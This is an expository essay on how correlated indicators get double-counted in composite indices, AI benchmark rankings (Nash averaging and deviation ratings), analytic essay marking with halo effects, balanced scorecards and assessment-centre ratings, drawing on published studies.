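Discounting is gentler, but it can be unfair. Paruolo and colleagues describe a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the scores are standardised and the only correlation is one of 0.7 between teaching and administrative work, publications have a ratio of 0.23 and the other two have 0.66 each. To make the three ratios equal, the dean would have to weight publications at 46% and the others at 27% each.

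That discount makes sense if the administration score is a second measure of teaching. But if teaching and administration are separate duties, like punctuality and care for the employer, the discount would penalize someone who teaches brilliantly and avoids committees for no good reason.

The OECD also warns that adjusting the weights of country indicators for correlation "could be dangerous when motivated by apparent redundancy". Its example is a pair of indicators on firms' internet use and websites.

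The OECD also points out that headings can end up with unequal weights when every indicator is weighted equally, since a heading with six indicators then counts three times as much as one with two. A designer can avoid this by setting the heading weights first, as the United Nations did with education.

### Weights from principal components

Principal components analysis replaces correlated indicators with uncorrelated weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across countries, among those whose squared weights add up to 1. Some designers use its weights for the index, which has the appeal of not having to choose the weights themselves.

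Weighting criteria by the first principal component is a bad way to avoid double counting. In the essay example, clarity and readability correlate at 0.9 and accuracy correlates with neither. The first component gives clarity and readability equal weight and accuracy none. The resulting sum has a variance of 1.9, compared with 1 for accuracy alone, so the method puts all the weight on the quality that the rubric measures twice. The OECD lists this among the method's weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to outliers, revised data and new countries.

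Changing the sample can reverse the weights. In the batch of essays that a professional editor had cleaned up, the marks for prose hardly varied, so if the method were applied to the unstandardised marks for that batch, the first component would give accuracy all the weight. A student's score would then depend on whether an editor had worked on the other essays, even though the rubric was the same. Country rankings have a similar problem, because adding a country may change the weights for all the others.

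The method is more useful for finding groups. The three components in the original essay data have variances of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1, which suggests that the three criteria measure about two things. The examiner can then read the criteria, decide that they measure prose and accuracy, and give each half of the total weight. If she instead weights them by the variances of the two large components, prose gets 1.9/2.9, or 66%, almost the same share as before.

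Paruolo and colleagues point out that weights that maximise variance are hard to explain because they have nothing to do with what the designers value. One index of product market regulation used principal components and later switched to a simpler method.

### Searching for weights that produce the intended importance

The remaining option is to decide how important each indicator should be and work backwards. If the relations are straight lines, the correlation ratio depends on the covariance between an indicator and the total. The targets therefore fix what those covariances should be, up to a common factor, and the weights follow:

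w is proportional to Σ⁻¹g

Σ contains the variances and covariances of the indicators. Each entry of g is an indicator's standard deviation multiplied by the square root of its target importance. Only one solution has weights that add up to 1. If it contains a negative weight, no set of positive weights will reach the targets.

In the example with reputation, research and teaching, the weights that make the three equally important are −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. All three indicators then have a correlation ratio of 0.47. But because the weight on reputation is negative, a university that improved its reputation would fall in the ranking, which would be unacceptable.

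Paruolo and colleagues applied the formula to the five indices in their set that use a weighted average, taking the nominal weights as the targets. Four of the five needed negative weights. (The sixth index, the 2010 Human Development Index, multiplies its components, and its three equally weighted headings already had similar ratios, between 0.84 and 0.90.)

Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights. That solution would raise the weight of "sustainable world" to 41% and cut that of "sustainable use of resources" to 16%, although the designers considered them equally important. A country that lost one point on the first would then need to gain about 2.6 points on the second to compensate. Equalising the two ratios would therefore impose a trade-off that the designers never wanted, which seems unjustified for a statistical property that few readers would notice.

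The targets are also flawed, because the correlation ratio depends on the square of the weight. Even if indicators are uncorrelated and have equal variances, one with twice the weight of another has four times the correlation ratio. An index can therefore fail this test without any double counting. The search is useful for showing designers that they have promised something impossible, but they usually shouldn't adopt the weights it finds.

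Paruolo and colleagues suggest that designers stop presenting weights as measures of importance and publish the correlation ratios alongside them. They also suggest keeping headings separate when high scores on one tend to go with low scores on another. Both suggestions are sensible and take little work.

They also suggest, as does the OECD, replacing the weighted sum with a method that does not let a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another. For example, the analyst can compare countries in pairs and add up the weights of the indicators on which each country does better. The weights then work like votes, which is closer to what people mean by importance. But this does not remove double counting, because duplicate indicators still get two votes. If essay A beats essay B on clarity and readability but loses on accuracy, it wins by two votes to one when the weights are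 equal.

### A copied test in a ranking of AI models

The designers of a country index at least choose each indicator deliberately. But benchmarks, the collections of tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, often grow as people add whatever tests they have. The overall score is usually a plain average of the test scores, so a skill that appears in many tests gets a lot of weight by accident.

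*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three systems that take three tests, then adds a fourth test that is a slight variant of the third. The last column shows the ratings from Nash averaging, the method the paper proposes instead.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Variant of test 3 | Average of three | Average of four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
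| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

System A goes from first to last and C from last to first, although the new test adds almost no information about either. The overlap is easy to fix if someone notices it. Averaging the third test with its variant before combining the result with the others gives 86.2 for A, 84.8 for B and 83.8 for C, which restores the original order.

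People may not notice redundant tests when there are hundreds of tests or when the public supplies them. Chatbot Arena, for example, is a website where anyone can submit prompts and compare two language models' answers. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that a person could raise a model's rating there by repeatedly submitting the kind of prompt it handles well.

### Nash averaging

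Nash averaging takes its weights from an imaginary game in which one player chooses a system, or a mixture of systems, to get a high score, and an opponent chooses a test, or a mixture of tests, to keep that score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. A system's rating is its average score across the tests, weighted by the opponent's equilibrium mixture.

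In the example with three tests, the opponent puts 69.7% of the weight on test 1, 30.3% on test 3 and none on test 2. System A then averages 0.697 × 89 + 0.303 × 76 = 85.06, System C averages 0.697 × 79 + 0.303 × 99 = 85.06, and System B averages 85. Moving weight from test 3 to test 1 would raise A's average, and moving it the other way would raise C's.

The first player chooses A 61% of the time and C 39% of the time. This mixture averages 85.06 on tests 1 and 3 but 85.5 on test 2, so the opponent has no reason to use test 2.

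Adding an exact copy of test 3 gives the opponent no new way to lower the scores. The opponent can split the 30.3% between the two copies in any proportion without changing the systems' ratings. To get a single answer, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium that spreads the weight most evenly, which gives each copy about 15%. The near-copy in the table makes no difference either, because the first player's mixture averages 85.27 on it.

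But the guarantee covers only exact copies. Suppose A and C had scored 75 and 98 on the variant, each one point lower than on the original, and B had scored 85 on both. The first player would then drop A and C and choose B every time, although the best rating would only fall from 85.06 to 85. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the scores can change the equilibrium abruptly.

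Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 players, mostly learning programs but including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than humans on this benchmark because it contained too many games that suited programs. This may be true, but the method gives the most weight to the games that are hardest for the players in the comparison, so it was always likely to favour a player who was good at what programs found difficult.

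In an extreme case, a benchmark includes a test on which every system scores 0. The opponent can then put all the weight on that test, which gives every system a rating of 0.

### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid this by adding a third player. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a test. The first player receives the first model's score minus the second's, and the second player receives the negative of that amount. The third player receives the size of the difference, and so looks for tests that separate the models. A test that every model fails gives the third player zero.

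A three-player game can have several Nash equilibria that lead to different ratings, and finding even one may take too long. Marris and colleagues therefore use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a rule for randomly drawing a combination of choices, such that no player could expect to gain by ignoring the rule and always making the same choice.

A model's deviation rating is the change in payoff that a player could expect from always choosing that model instead of following the equilibrium. The rating is at most zero. Many equilibria usually exist, so the method first makes the largest of these changes as low as possible, fixes it, and then does the same for the next largest until every option has a rating. Each step is a linear program that standard software can solve. More than one equilibrium may remain, but they all give the same ratings.

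Ratings are clone-invariant if copying an option leaves all of them unchanged. The ratings here have this property because a copied option adds only a condition the equilibrium already had to meet. Earlier clone-invariant ratings worked only for two players with directly opposed interests, and Marris and colleagues extended them to any number of players with any mixture of interests.

On August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, deviation ratings put four models in joint first place: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was strong on a different task; Claude, for example, was strong at writing code and Gemini at summarising. Marris and colleagues consider this tie closer to how people read such results, since no model was best at everything. That seems fair, but the tie won't help much if a company has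 to choose one model for general office work.

Marris and colleagues also returned to the Atari games with a newer set of programs. The human ranked 18th out of 20 by plain average and 7th by deviation ratings in the three-player game. The human had tied for first place in 2018, so a human's standing can depend greatly on the other players and on the rules of the imaginary game.

### What clone-invariant ratings give up

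An evaluator who uses a plain average can make an important test count double by listing it twice or by doubling its weight. Under a clone-invariant rating, listing it twice has no effect. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls invariance to copied tasks "highly constraining" because it leaves no way to mark some tasks as more important than others. It also warns that Nash averaging may judge systems on only a few tasks out of many. This happened in the small example, where A's score of 93 on test 2 did not count. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves list the evaluator's loss of control over the weights as a drawback.

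These methods also identify copies by their scores, not by what they test. Suppose every model in a comparison happens to get the same score for first-aid advice as for tax advice. A clone-invariant rating treats the two tests as one, although a hospital would care about the first and an accountant about the second. The OECD warns against this mistake with its two internet indicators, but here it happens automatically. If a new model then does well on tax and badly on first aid, the two tests are no longer copies, and the older models' ratings may change too. Clone invariance also does not guarantee anything about the combined weight of two tests that correlate at 0.9 but are not exact copies.

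Deviation ratings make the most sense for an open collection of prompts, where nobody can check every submission and some people may be trying to manipulate the result. For a benchmark of a few dozen tests, it is probably better to read the tests, group those that measure the same skill and choose a weight for each group. This takes judgement and some work, but other people can see the weights and dispute them.

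## Marking essays criterion by criterion

The tests in a benchmark are separate tasks, so a good answer on one does not directly raise the score on another. An essay is a single text, and often one person gives all the marks. In analytic marking, the reader scores several criteria separately, rather than giving one overall score as in holistic marking. When one reader gives all the analytic marks, her impression of one quality can affect her marks for the others, which is called the halo effect.

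The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) recount in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* that he was reviewing a 1915 study in which people had rated the same men on intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. The ratings were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". The evenness is suspicious because one would expect intelligence to correlate more with technical skill than with reliability. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this influenced every rating.

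Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, add that a reader who is tired or doesn't know the guidelines well may fail to keep the criteria apart. Any agreement that comes from the reader is called **illusory halo**, while agreement that comes from the essays, because the qualities really do go together, is called **true halo**.

Illusory halo can turn one minor criterion into a major one. Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, asked 200 trainee teachers to mark stories by sixth-grade learners of English on nine qualities, and compared the marks with those of experts. Spelling and vocabulary influenced the other marks most. The trainees' marks for communicative effect, and for the complexity and correctness of the grammar, depended mainly on qualities other than the ones named. A rubric that gave spelling a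 ninth of the weight would therefore reward it several times over. (The comparison treats the experts as free of halo, which they may not be.)

### Three peaks in a state writing test

Humphry and Heldsinger studied a test that Western Australia gave to whole year groups. About 87,000 pupils a year wrote a story, and about 200 trained markers scored the stories on nine criteria. The rubric was a grid, with a row for each criterion and a column for each level of quality. Seven of the criteria had the same scale, from 0 to 7.

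The writing totals had three peaks, near 9, 18 and 27 points out of 60, which are the totals for pupils who get 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55% of pupils got the same mark on at least seven of the nine criteria. In one large high school, about 40% of the pupils had totals between 25 and 29, so the test hardly distinguished them. The same population's reading and mathematics scores had no such peaks, and the writing peaks did not match the year groups' averages.

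General impressions seemed the likely cause of the halo effect, because markers had to give an "on-balance judgement" of the whole story before scoring anything else. To test this, Humphry and Heldsinger had 27 markers score 632 stories, with each marker scoring only one criterion. Nine people therefore marked each story without knowing each other's scores, but the halo effect remained.

The trial shows that the pattern didn't depend on markers repeating their own earlier marks. It doesn't rule out general impressions as the main cause, though Humphry and Heldsinger thought it did. Nine people who read the same story can form much the same impression of it, and each can let that impression affect the one criterion he is marking.

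They then examined the wording and found overlap in the descriptions of the levels, though little is apparent from the names of the criteria. A pupil gets a 2 for form if she "writes a story with a beginning and a complication", a 2 for text organisation if she "writes a text with two or more connected ideas", and a 2 for subject matter if her story "has some internal consistency of ideas". A story with a beginning and a complication has two connected ideas almost by definition, and connected ideas are to some extent consistent. The pupil therefore gets six points for one modest achievement, under three criteria that together supply 21 of the 60 points available.

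Humphry and Heldsinger rewrote the descriptions to remove any direct overlap between them, but kept the same number of levels for most criteria. When twenty markers then scored 300 stories, the halo effect fell only modestly.

There is no particular reason why markers using the grid should be able to distinguish the same number of levels in spelling, paragraphing and plot. If a scale has more levels than markers can tell apart, they have to invent distinctions, and the easiest way is to repeat the level they gave on the other criteria. If it has too few, they cannot record differences they see.

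For the final version, a team compared about 100 stories and described the differences in quality they could find on each criterion. They found seven levels of vocabulary, for example, but only three of paragraphing.

| Original rubric | Redesigned rubric |
|---|---|
| On-balance judgement (0–7) | On-balance judgement (0–6) |
| Spelling (0–5) | Spelling (0–5) |
| Vocabulary (0–7) | Vocabulary (0–6) |
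| Sentence control (0–7) | Sentence structure (0–6) |
| Punctuation (0–6) | Punctuation of sentences (0–2), punctuation within sentences (0–3) |
| Form of writing, subject matter, text organisation, purpose and audience (0–7 each) | Narrative structure (0–4), ideas (0–5), paragraphing (0–2), characterisation and setting (0–3) |
| Total: 60 | Total: 42 |

In a later year, about 200 markers used the new rubric to mark about 72,000 stories. The totals had three peaks in each of the five years before the change and a single peak in each of the three years after it. Australia later based the rubric for its national writing test on the new version.

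### Did the grid cause the halo?

The timing leaves little doubt that the new rubric changed the distribution of totals, but it is less clear which part of the redesign did so. Humphry and Heldsinger mainly blame the equal numbers of levels, but the team also rewrote the descriptions, split one criterion in two and replaced four others. Testing the number of levels separately would be difficult because every level needs its own description. The trial with new wording shows that removing the overlap was not enough by itself, but it doesn't show whether changing only the levels would have been.

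Humphry and Heldsinger also ran two simulations. In the first, markers tended to repeat the same score across criteria, and the peaks appeared. In the second, pupils' levels actually matched across the criteria but markers did not have that tendency, and there were no peaks. This is good evidence that the peaks came from the marking, though it doesn't show what in the rubric led markers to score that way.

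A more serious problem is that the peaks could disappear even if the halo did not. A marker might judge only the overall quality of a story, convert that judgement to each scale in proportion and round to the nearest mark. With nine scales from 0 to 7, all her marks would go up at the same levels of overall quality, so she could produce only eight different totals. On the redesigned rubric, her mark for vocabulary would go up at different levels from her mark for paragraphing, and she could produce 18 different totals. The distribution would be much smoother, although she would still be judging only overall quality.

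Correlations between the criteria before and after the change would be better evidence. Their average can be estimated roughly from the internal reliability of the marks, which was about 0.96 for the old rubric and 0.94 for the new one. If these figures behave like the reliability in the Spearman–Brown formula, the average correlation fell from about 0.73 to 0.61. The new rubric's ten criteria would then be equivalent to about 1.5 uncorrelated ones, compared with 1.3 for the old rubric's nine. Even this small gain may be partly due to a change in the pupils, because the earlier data included grade 9 and the later data stopped at grade 7. Much of the remaining correlation is probably true halo, because when pupils are several years apart in school, the older ones write better in nearly every respect.

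In a separate study, Humphry and Heldsinger compared scores from the new rubric with a ranking that 20 judges produced by comparing pairs of texts. The two correlated at 0.92. The rubric's total is evidently a good measure of overall quality, but the correlation doesn't show whether its criteria measure different things.

The redesign also changed the weights. Because the total is a plain sum, a criterion with more levels can contribute more points. Vocabulary now contributes up to six points and paragraphing up to two because markers can distinguish more levels of vocabulary. Nobody decided that vocabulary was three times as important. An examiner can avoid this by converting every criterion to a common scale before applying weights.

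Both versions also keep the on-balance judgement as a criterion and add it to the others, which is meant to allow for a story that is better than the sum of its parts. But a marker's overall judgement presumably reflects the plot, vocabulary and sentences too, so those qualities are counted twice.

### Six groups of readers and the same essays

In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) of the testing company Pearson kept the criteria the same but changed who marked them. They used 2,000 explanatory essays by seventh-grade pupils. The four criteria, each marked from 0 to 3, were development of ideas, organisation, voice, and conventions such as spelling and punctuation.

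Six groups of 40 trained raters took part. Four of the groups marked one criterion each, the fifth marked all four, and the sixth gave a single overall score. Two randomly chosen raters from every group read each essay, and Lai and colleagues added the pair's marks together.

When different people mark development and organisation, one person's mood or liking for the essay cannot raise both marks. If the marks still correlate, the cause must be the essay itself or something about it that affects different readers in the same way. Any extra correlation when the same people mark both criteria is illusory halo. Earlier attempts to measure halo failed because they required knowing the real correlation between the qualities, which this design does not.

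| Pair of criteria | Different raters | Same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Every correlation is higher when the same raters mark both criteria. Lai and colleagues estimate that illusory halo accounts for 16% to 24% of each of these higher correlations. The rest remains when each rater marks only one criterion. By the formula for the effective number of criteria, the four criteria are equivalent to 1.3 uncorrelated criteria when the same raters mark them all, and 1.5 when different raters do.

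Lai and colleagues did not assign the raters to groups at random, and the groups worked at two centres. In the group that marked only development, 85% of the raters were under 60, compared with 40% of those who marked everything. But raters agreed with one another about equally often in each group, so it seems unlikely that one group was better at the job.

The all-criteria raters' marks also did poorly on discriminant validity, the evidence that scores meant to measure different things do so. Marks for the same criterion by different groups should agree better than marks for different criteria by the same group. Instead, who marked the essay mattered more than which criterion they were marking. The all-criteria raters' marks for development and organisation correlated at 0.73, while development marks from the two arrangements correlated at 0.61.

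### What halo does to a total

Halo made almost no difference to the balance between the criteria, because it raised all the correlations by similar amounts. If a school standardises the four marks and adds them, conventions has an effective weight of 23% whether the raters are different or the same. But where spelling influences the other marks, as it did with the trainee teachers, good spellers gain.

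The greater harm here is to the accuracy of the total, and the usual statistics obscure it. The Spearman–Brown formula overstates the reliability of the total when one rater marks all four criteria, because that rater's errors are not independent. By this formula, the total of four marks has a reliability of 0.89 if they correlate at 0.67, but only 0.82 if they correlate at 0.54, so the all-criteria raters look more reliable.

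Agreement between different raters gives a better estimate of reliability. When two raters each marked only the same single criterion, their marks correlated at about 0.5. Their errors are independent of those on the other criteria, so the total from the four single-criterion groups has a reliability of about 0.87. That total correlates at 0.78 with the total from the all-criteria raters. If both totals reflect the same underlying quality, the reliability of the all-criteria total is 0.78² / 0.87, or about 0.70, which is lower than that of the single-criterion total even though the all-criteria total appeared more reliable.

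This is weaker evidence for assigning each criterion to a different marker than it seems, because eight people marked each essay under that arrangement and only two under the other. By the same formula, a total from eight people who each marked all four criteria would have a reliability of about 0.90. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more readers, not from dividing the criteria between them. Dividing the criteria does save each reader some work, and it stops one person's impression from affecting several marks, which matters if someone will use the marks separately.

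Either way, several people must read every essay. A remedy that needs only one marker is to mark all the candidates on one criterion before starting on the next. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, which concerns written applications to an occupational therapy course, cites research in which this method reduced halo. The method suits applications made up of separate answers. With essays, the marker would have to reread each one for every criterion, and might well remember what she thought of it.

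### Two qualities at best

Lai and colleagues also compared two statistical models of the marks from the single-criterion and all-criteria groups, to separate the effect of an essay's quality on each criterion from the effect of how people had marked it. In the simpler model, each mark depends on the essay's quality on that criterion, plus random error. The other model, which fitted much better, adds one factor that affects all the marks from the single-criterion raters and another that affects all the marks from the all-criteria raters. The factor for the all-criteria raters had between four and six times the variance of any of the four criteria, which they interpret as halo.

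Most of that factor probably isn't illusory, though. A similar factor, with about twice the variance of most of the criteria, appeared in the marks from raters who each scored only one criterion. The two factors correlated at 0.91. Lai and colleagues found this odd, but it makes sense if both factors largely represent how good the essay was overall. They could also represent a feature that impressed everyone, such as length or neat phrasing. Eckes and Jin call this possibility a common rater halo effect. It could also explain why the halo persisted when nine Australian markers scored one criterion each, since splitting the criteria between markers cannot remove a bias they all share.

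For the same reason, the model's estimates of the correlations between the criteria are hard to interpret. Development and conventions correlate at −0.11 after the model removes the two general factors, but their raw correlation between separate raters was 0.42. The model has probably removed general writing ability along with the halo, so the negative correlation does not show that pupils with better ideas spell slightly worse.

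To find out how many qualities the marks distinguish, Lai and colleagues set aside the all-criteria raters and fitted models with one, two, four and five factors to the other marks. The four-factor model fitted best by one measure, but the one-factor model was slightly better by another, which penalizes complicated models more heavily. In the best four-factor model, organisation and voice correlated at 0.99, and development correlated with them at 0.82 and 0.87. These correlations are higher than those in the table because the model allows for random error in the marks. Lai and colleagues concluded that the marks distinguished two qualities at best, conventions and everything else, and even these correlated at 0.85.

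This may be because people can distinguish only a few qualities as they read, or because seventh-grade essays differ in only a few ways. If the essays are the reason, scores for organisation and voice might diverge in a more varied batch.

For the raters who gave one overall score, a model in which that score depended on ideas, organisation, voice and conventions fitted no better than one that left out conventions. These raters seem to have judged mainly the first three criteria, with conventions mattering little beyond what it had in common with them. Adding four equally weighted marks gives conventions a quarter of the nominal weight, which may be more than a reader would give it in an overall judgement.

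### Detecting halo without extra readers

Most examination boards cannot afford six groups of raters, so statisticians have looked for signs of halo in ordinary marks. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, try to identify the individual raters who are prone to it. Their method extends a standard model of examination marks, in which

log odds of a mark of k rather than k − 1 = candidate's ability − difficulty of that step on the criterion − rater's severity

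The extension sorts raters into two classes. Each criterion has its own difficulty for normal raters, but all criteria share one difficulty for halo raters, because these raters do not distinguish between criteria. The model estimates the probability that each rater belongs to the halo class.

Suppose two pass-or-fail criteria have difficulties of −1 and +1, and the candidate and rater are both average (0 on their scales). A normal rater passes this candidate 73% of the time on the easy criterion and 27% on the hard one. A halo rater passes the candidate 50% of the time on each. Over many candidates, the halo rater can be identified because she passes about as many on the hard criterion as on the easy one.

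Eckes and Jin report that, in simulations, the method put over 99% of raters in the correct class. Jin and Chiu found that it needs enough candidates per rater and works better with more criteria. They also applied it to three real datasets and found illusory halo even among experienced raters, though it was less likely with more criteria.

Eckes and Jin then tried the method on a German language examination, with less success. In one set of essays, 18 raters used three criteria, and the model gave no clear evidence of halo in any rater. In the other, 12 raters used nine criteria, and the model identified three of them as probable halo raters. The model did not fit the marks better than the standard model in either set. Allowing for halo moved candidates by about one place in the ranking on average.

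Eckes and Jin say the method may have missed some halo because each rater had marked only about 30 essays and the criteria were similar in difficulty. If every criterion is equally hard, a halo rater and a normal rater produce the same pattern of marks, so the model cannot distinguish them.

A more basic limitation is that the model gives each candidate a single ability, so a normal rater's marks on different criteria differ only by chance or because some criteria are harder. It cannot represent a candidate who is good at organisation and bad at spelling. It would also miss a rater who judged only the general impression but always added a mark for an easy criterion, even though her marks would correlate perfectly. The method is therefore a reasonable way to find raters who give the same mark on every criterion, but a poor test of whether the criteria measure different things.

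The 1993 halo review by Murphy et al. concluded that nobody can separate true from illusory halo in most practical settings. Eckes and Jin believe the new model has overturned that conclusion. This seems premature, because the model detects only a narrow kind of halo and they found little of it in their own data.

Onscreen marking software can record how long each rater takes, which provides another kind of evidence. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) combines these times with the same type of model. This is sensible, since a rater who spends ten seconds on nine criteria can hardly have considered each one. But speed is ambiguous, because an experienced rater may be both quick and careful, and a slow one may spend the time forming a general impression.

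### Marks for the pupil and marks for the total

Defenders of analytic marking can accept most of these findings and still want separate marks. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that pupils learn little from an overall score about why they got it or how to improve. Reddy and Andrade, in a review that Humphry and Heldsinger quote, argue that rubrics "can teach as well as evaluate" when pupils use them on work in progress. On this view, separate marks aren't meant to rank pupils, so it doesn't matter if four of them produce nearly the same order as one would.

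This reply works well for the descriptions, since a pupil who gets 2 on every criterion can still read what a 3 for organisation requires and try to do it. It is weaker when teachers use the marks to identify a pupil's strengths and weaknesses, because their advice is then only as reliable as the differences between the marks.

Correlations published by Lai and colleagues show how much the gap between a pupil's marks on two criteria depends on who is marking. The gap between development and conventions correlates at 0.40 between raters who marked a single criterion and raters who marked them all. For organisation and voice, the figure is 0.20. One essay therefore gives a teacher some evidence for telling a pupil that her spelling is behind her ideas, but if he tells her that her organisation is better than her voice, other markers might easily say the opposite. Averaging marks over several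 essays would make both comparisons more reliable, provided that the same marker's habits do not affect every essay.

A school can keep the separate marks for pupils without giving them equal weights in the total. As with clarity and readability, it can average development, organisation and voice into one mark, composition, before setting the weights. If composition gets 75%, the total is the same as with four equal weights. If it gets 50%, the effective weight of conventions rises from 23% to about 55%, which few English teachers would want. The high correlations therefore don't mean that the three criteria had too much weight.

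Extra criteria also barely make the total more accurate if the same person marks them. By the estimates above, the total of one person's marks on all four criteria has a reliability of about 0.53, and adding a second reader raises it to 0.70. Whatever impression affected the reader's marks on those four criteria would also affect the mark on a fifth, so a school with money for more marking should spend it on a second reader.

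## Scorecards and assessment centres: how many measures people can use

A school that adds up marks uses a formula that anyone can check. Managers more often read through a list of results and then judge how well someone has done. Without written weights, nobody can calculate how much a repeated quality has counted. A manager may also ignore part of a long list, whereas a formula uses every result.

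### Business measures under four headings

The balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992, is a list of this kind. It groups a business unit's measures under four headings: finance, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. A chain of shops might list profit under finance, repeat purchases under customers, late deliveries under internal processes and hours of staff training under learning and growth. Kaplan and Norton wanted executives to look beyond financial results, which mostly describe the past.

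In a 2002 paper, *A note on the judgmental effects of the balanced scorecard's information organization*, Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio tested whether the headings affect people's judgements. MBA students evaluated managers from a set of measures. Some saw the measures under the four headings, while others saw the same measures without headings. Lipe and Salterio also varied whether the unusually good or bad results all fell under one heading or were spread over several.

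Students who saw the headings gave more moderate evaluations than students who saw the plain list, but only when the unusual results all fell under one heading rather than being spread out. Grouping related measures therefore reduced how much weight students gave them.

This is roughly the right result if the grouped measures overlap. Customer satisfaction, repeat purchases and complaints may all reflect one fact, that customers like the shop, and a reader who sees them together may treat them as one piece of good news. But headings do not affect a plain weighted sum unless someone changes the weights.

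But the discount depends on the layout, which may not match the real overlap. If the company lists returns of faulty goods under internal processes and complaints about faulty goods under customers, the headings don't show the reader that the two are related. Two separate achievements under one heading may get less credit than they deserve. The experiment also had no correct evaluation to compare the students' judgements with, so it can't show that the headings improved those judgements.

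Evaluators also tend to favour measures that are easy to compare. *The Balanced Scorecard*, by Banker, Chang and Pizzini, reports a scorecard experiment that confirmed Lipe and Salterio's finding that evaluators rely more on measures common to several business units than on measures unique to one. The pattern reversed for measures linked to a unit's strategy, but only when the evaluators received detailed information about that strategy. A measure added to a company's scorecard can therefore have little effect because nobody has explained why it matters.

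### Three, six or nine dimensions

An assessment centre is a procedure for choosing or promoting staff. Trained assessors watch candidates take part in several exercises, such as role plays and group discussions. After each exercise, the assessors usually rate every candidate on several dimensions, such as leadership and communication. The German armed forces developed an early version to select officers, and by the 1970s hundreds of North American organisations were using the method.

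In *Number of Assessment Center Dimensions as a Determinant of Assessor Accuracy*, Gaugler and Thornton (1989) trained 131 undergraduates as assessors. Each student used 3, 6 or 9 dimensions to rate the performances of people the researchers had enlisted to play candidates.

The experiment measured how accurately students, acting as assessors, observed what candidates did, classified each piece of behaviour under a dimension, and gave ratings. Students who used few dimensions classified behaviour and rated candidates more accurately than those who used many. The number of dimensions did not affect how accurately they observed the candidates.

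Shortening the list also made no difference to discriminant validity, meaning the students were no better at telling the remaining dimensions apart. The gain seems to have come from the lighter workload. Gaugler and Thornton recommend limiting the mental demands on assessors, for example by using as few dimensions as possible.

That is reasonable advice, but the classification result is weaker support for it than it seems, because someone who sorted behaviour at random would be right a third of the time with three dimensions and a ninth of the time with nine. Undergraduates may also find nine dimensions harder than experienced assessors do. The experiment also measured accuracy only on the dimensions that the students rated, so it didn't account for the information an employer loses by dropping a quality that matters for the job.

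### Whether assessors measure the dimensions at all

If assessors can't distinguish the dimensions, the exact number matters less. Dewberry (2024), in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, reviewed four studies of real assessment centres covering nearly 4,500 people. Those assessed included applicants for shop work in New Zealand, staff of a large American government organisation, candidates for senior management in South-East Asia, and British police officers.

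The studies used generalizability theory, a method that divides the variation in ratings among its possible sources. If Ann gets high ratings on everything in every exercise, the ratings reflect her general performance. If she gets high ratings on everything in the role play and low ratings on everything in the group discussion, the difference comes from the exercises. If she gets high ratings for communication and low ratings for planning in both exercises, the difference comes from the dimensions, which most centres are designed to measure.

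Employers usually average a candidate's ratings for each dimension over the exercises. In those averages, general performance accounted for a third to a half of the variation, differences between exercises for a quarter to a third, and the dimensions for only 1% to 2%. A report that a candidate is good at communication and bad at planning therefore mostly reflects general performance and differences between exercises.

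Candidates might also be good at communication in some exercises and not in others. Differences of this kind accounted for 9% and 15% of the variation in two of the studies, but only 2% in the police study. Dewberry suspects that the larger figures are an artefact of centres in which each exercise covers only some of the dimensions. If the role play is the only exercise that covers tact, a candidate who does well in it will get a good score for tact, even if tact wasn't the reason they did well.

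Defenders of assessment centres had cited an earlier analysis in which dimensions accounted for 22% of the variation. That analysis separated only exercises and dimensions, so some of the 22% may have come from other sources. Poor agreement between assessors doesn't explain the low figures either. In the American study, ratings after an exercise had a reliability of 0.76 with one assessor and 0.87 with two. The assessors agreed fairly well about how good each candidate was, but their ratings didn't separate the dimensions.

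The four studies are less independent than their range of countries suggests, because Duncan Jackson led three of them and Dewberry worked on two of those. But the American study came from a different team and reached the same result.

A better reason for caution is that the assessors were mostly managers and supervisors. Sagie and Magnezy found in *Assessor type, number of distinguishable dimension categories, and assessment centre construct validity* that psychologists' ratings reflected all the intended dimensions, while a different statistical model fitted the managers' ratings. Dewberry replies that using psychologists makes only a modest difference to how well a centre predicts job performance. But a centre could predict performance equally well with either group even if only the psychologists could tell leadership from communication. Sagie and Magnezy's study used an older method that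 can confuse the sources of variation, so it is worth repeating with the newer one.

Short lists of dimensions did not solve the problem. The New Zealand centre had only five dimensions, and the South-East Asian centre kept the number in each exercise to a minimum. Some analyses find evidence for two or three broad dimensions, which is close to what Lai and colleagues found in essay marks, where there were at most two distinct qualities.

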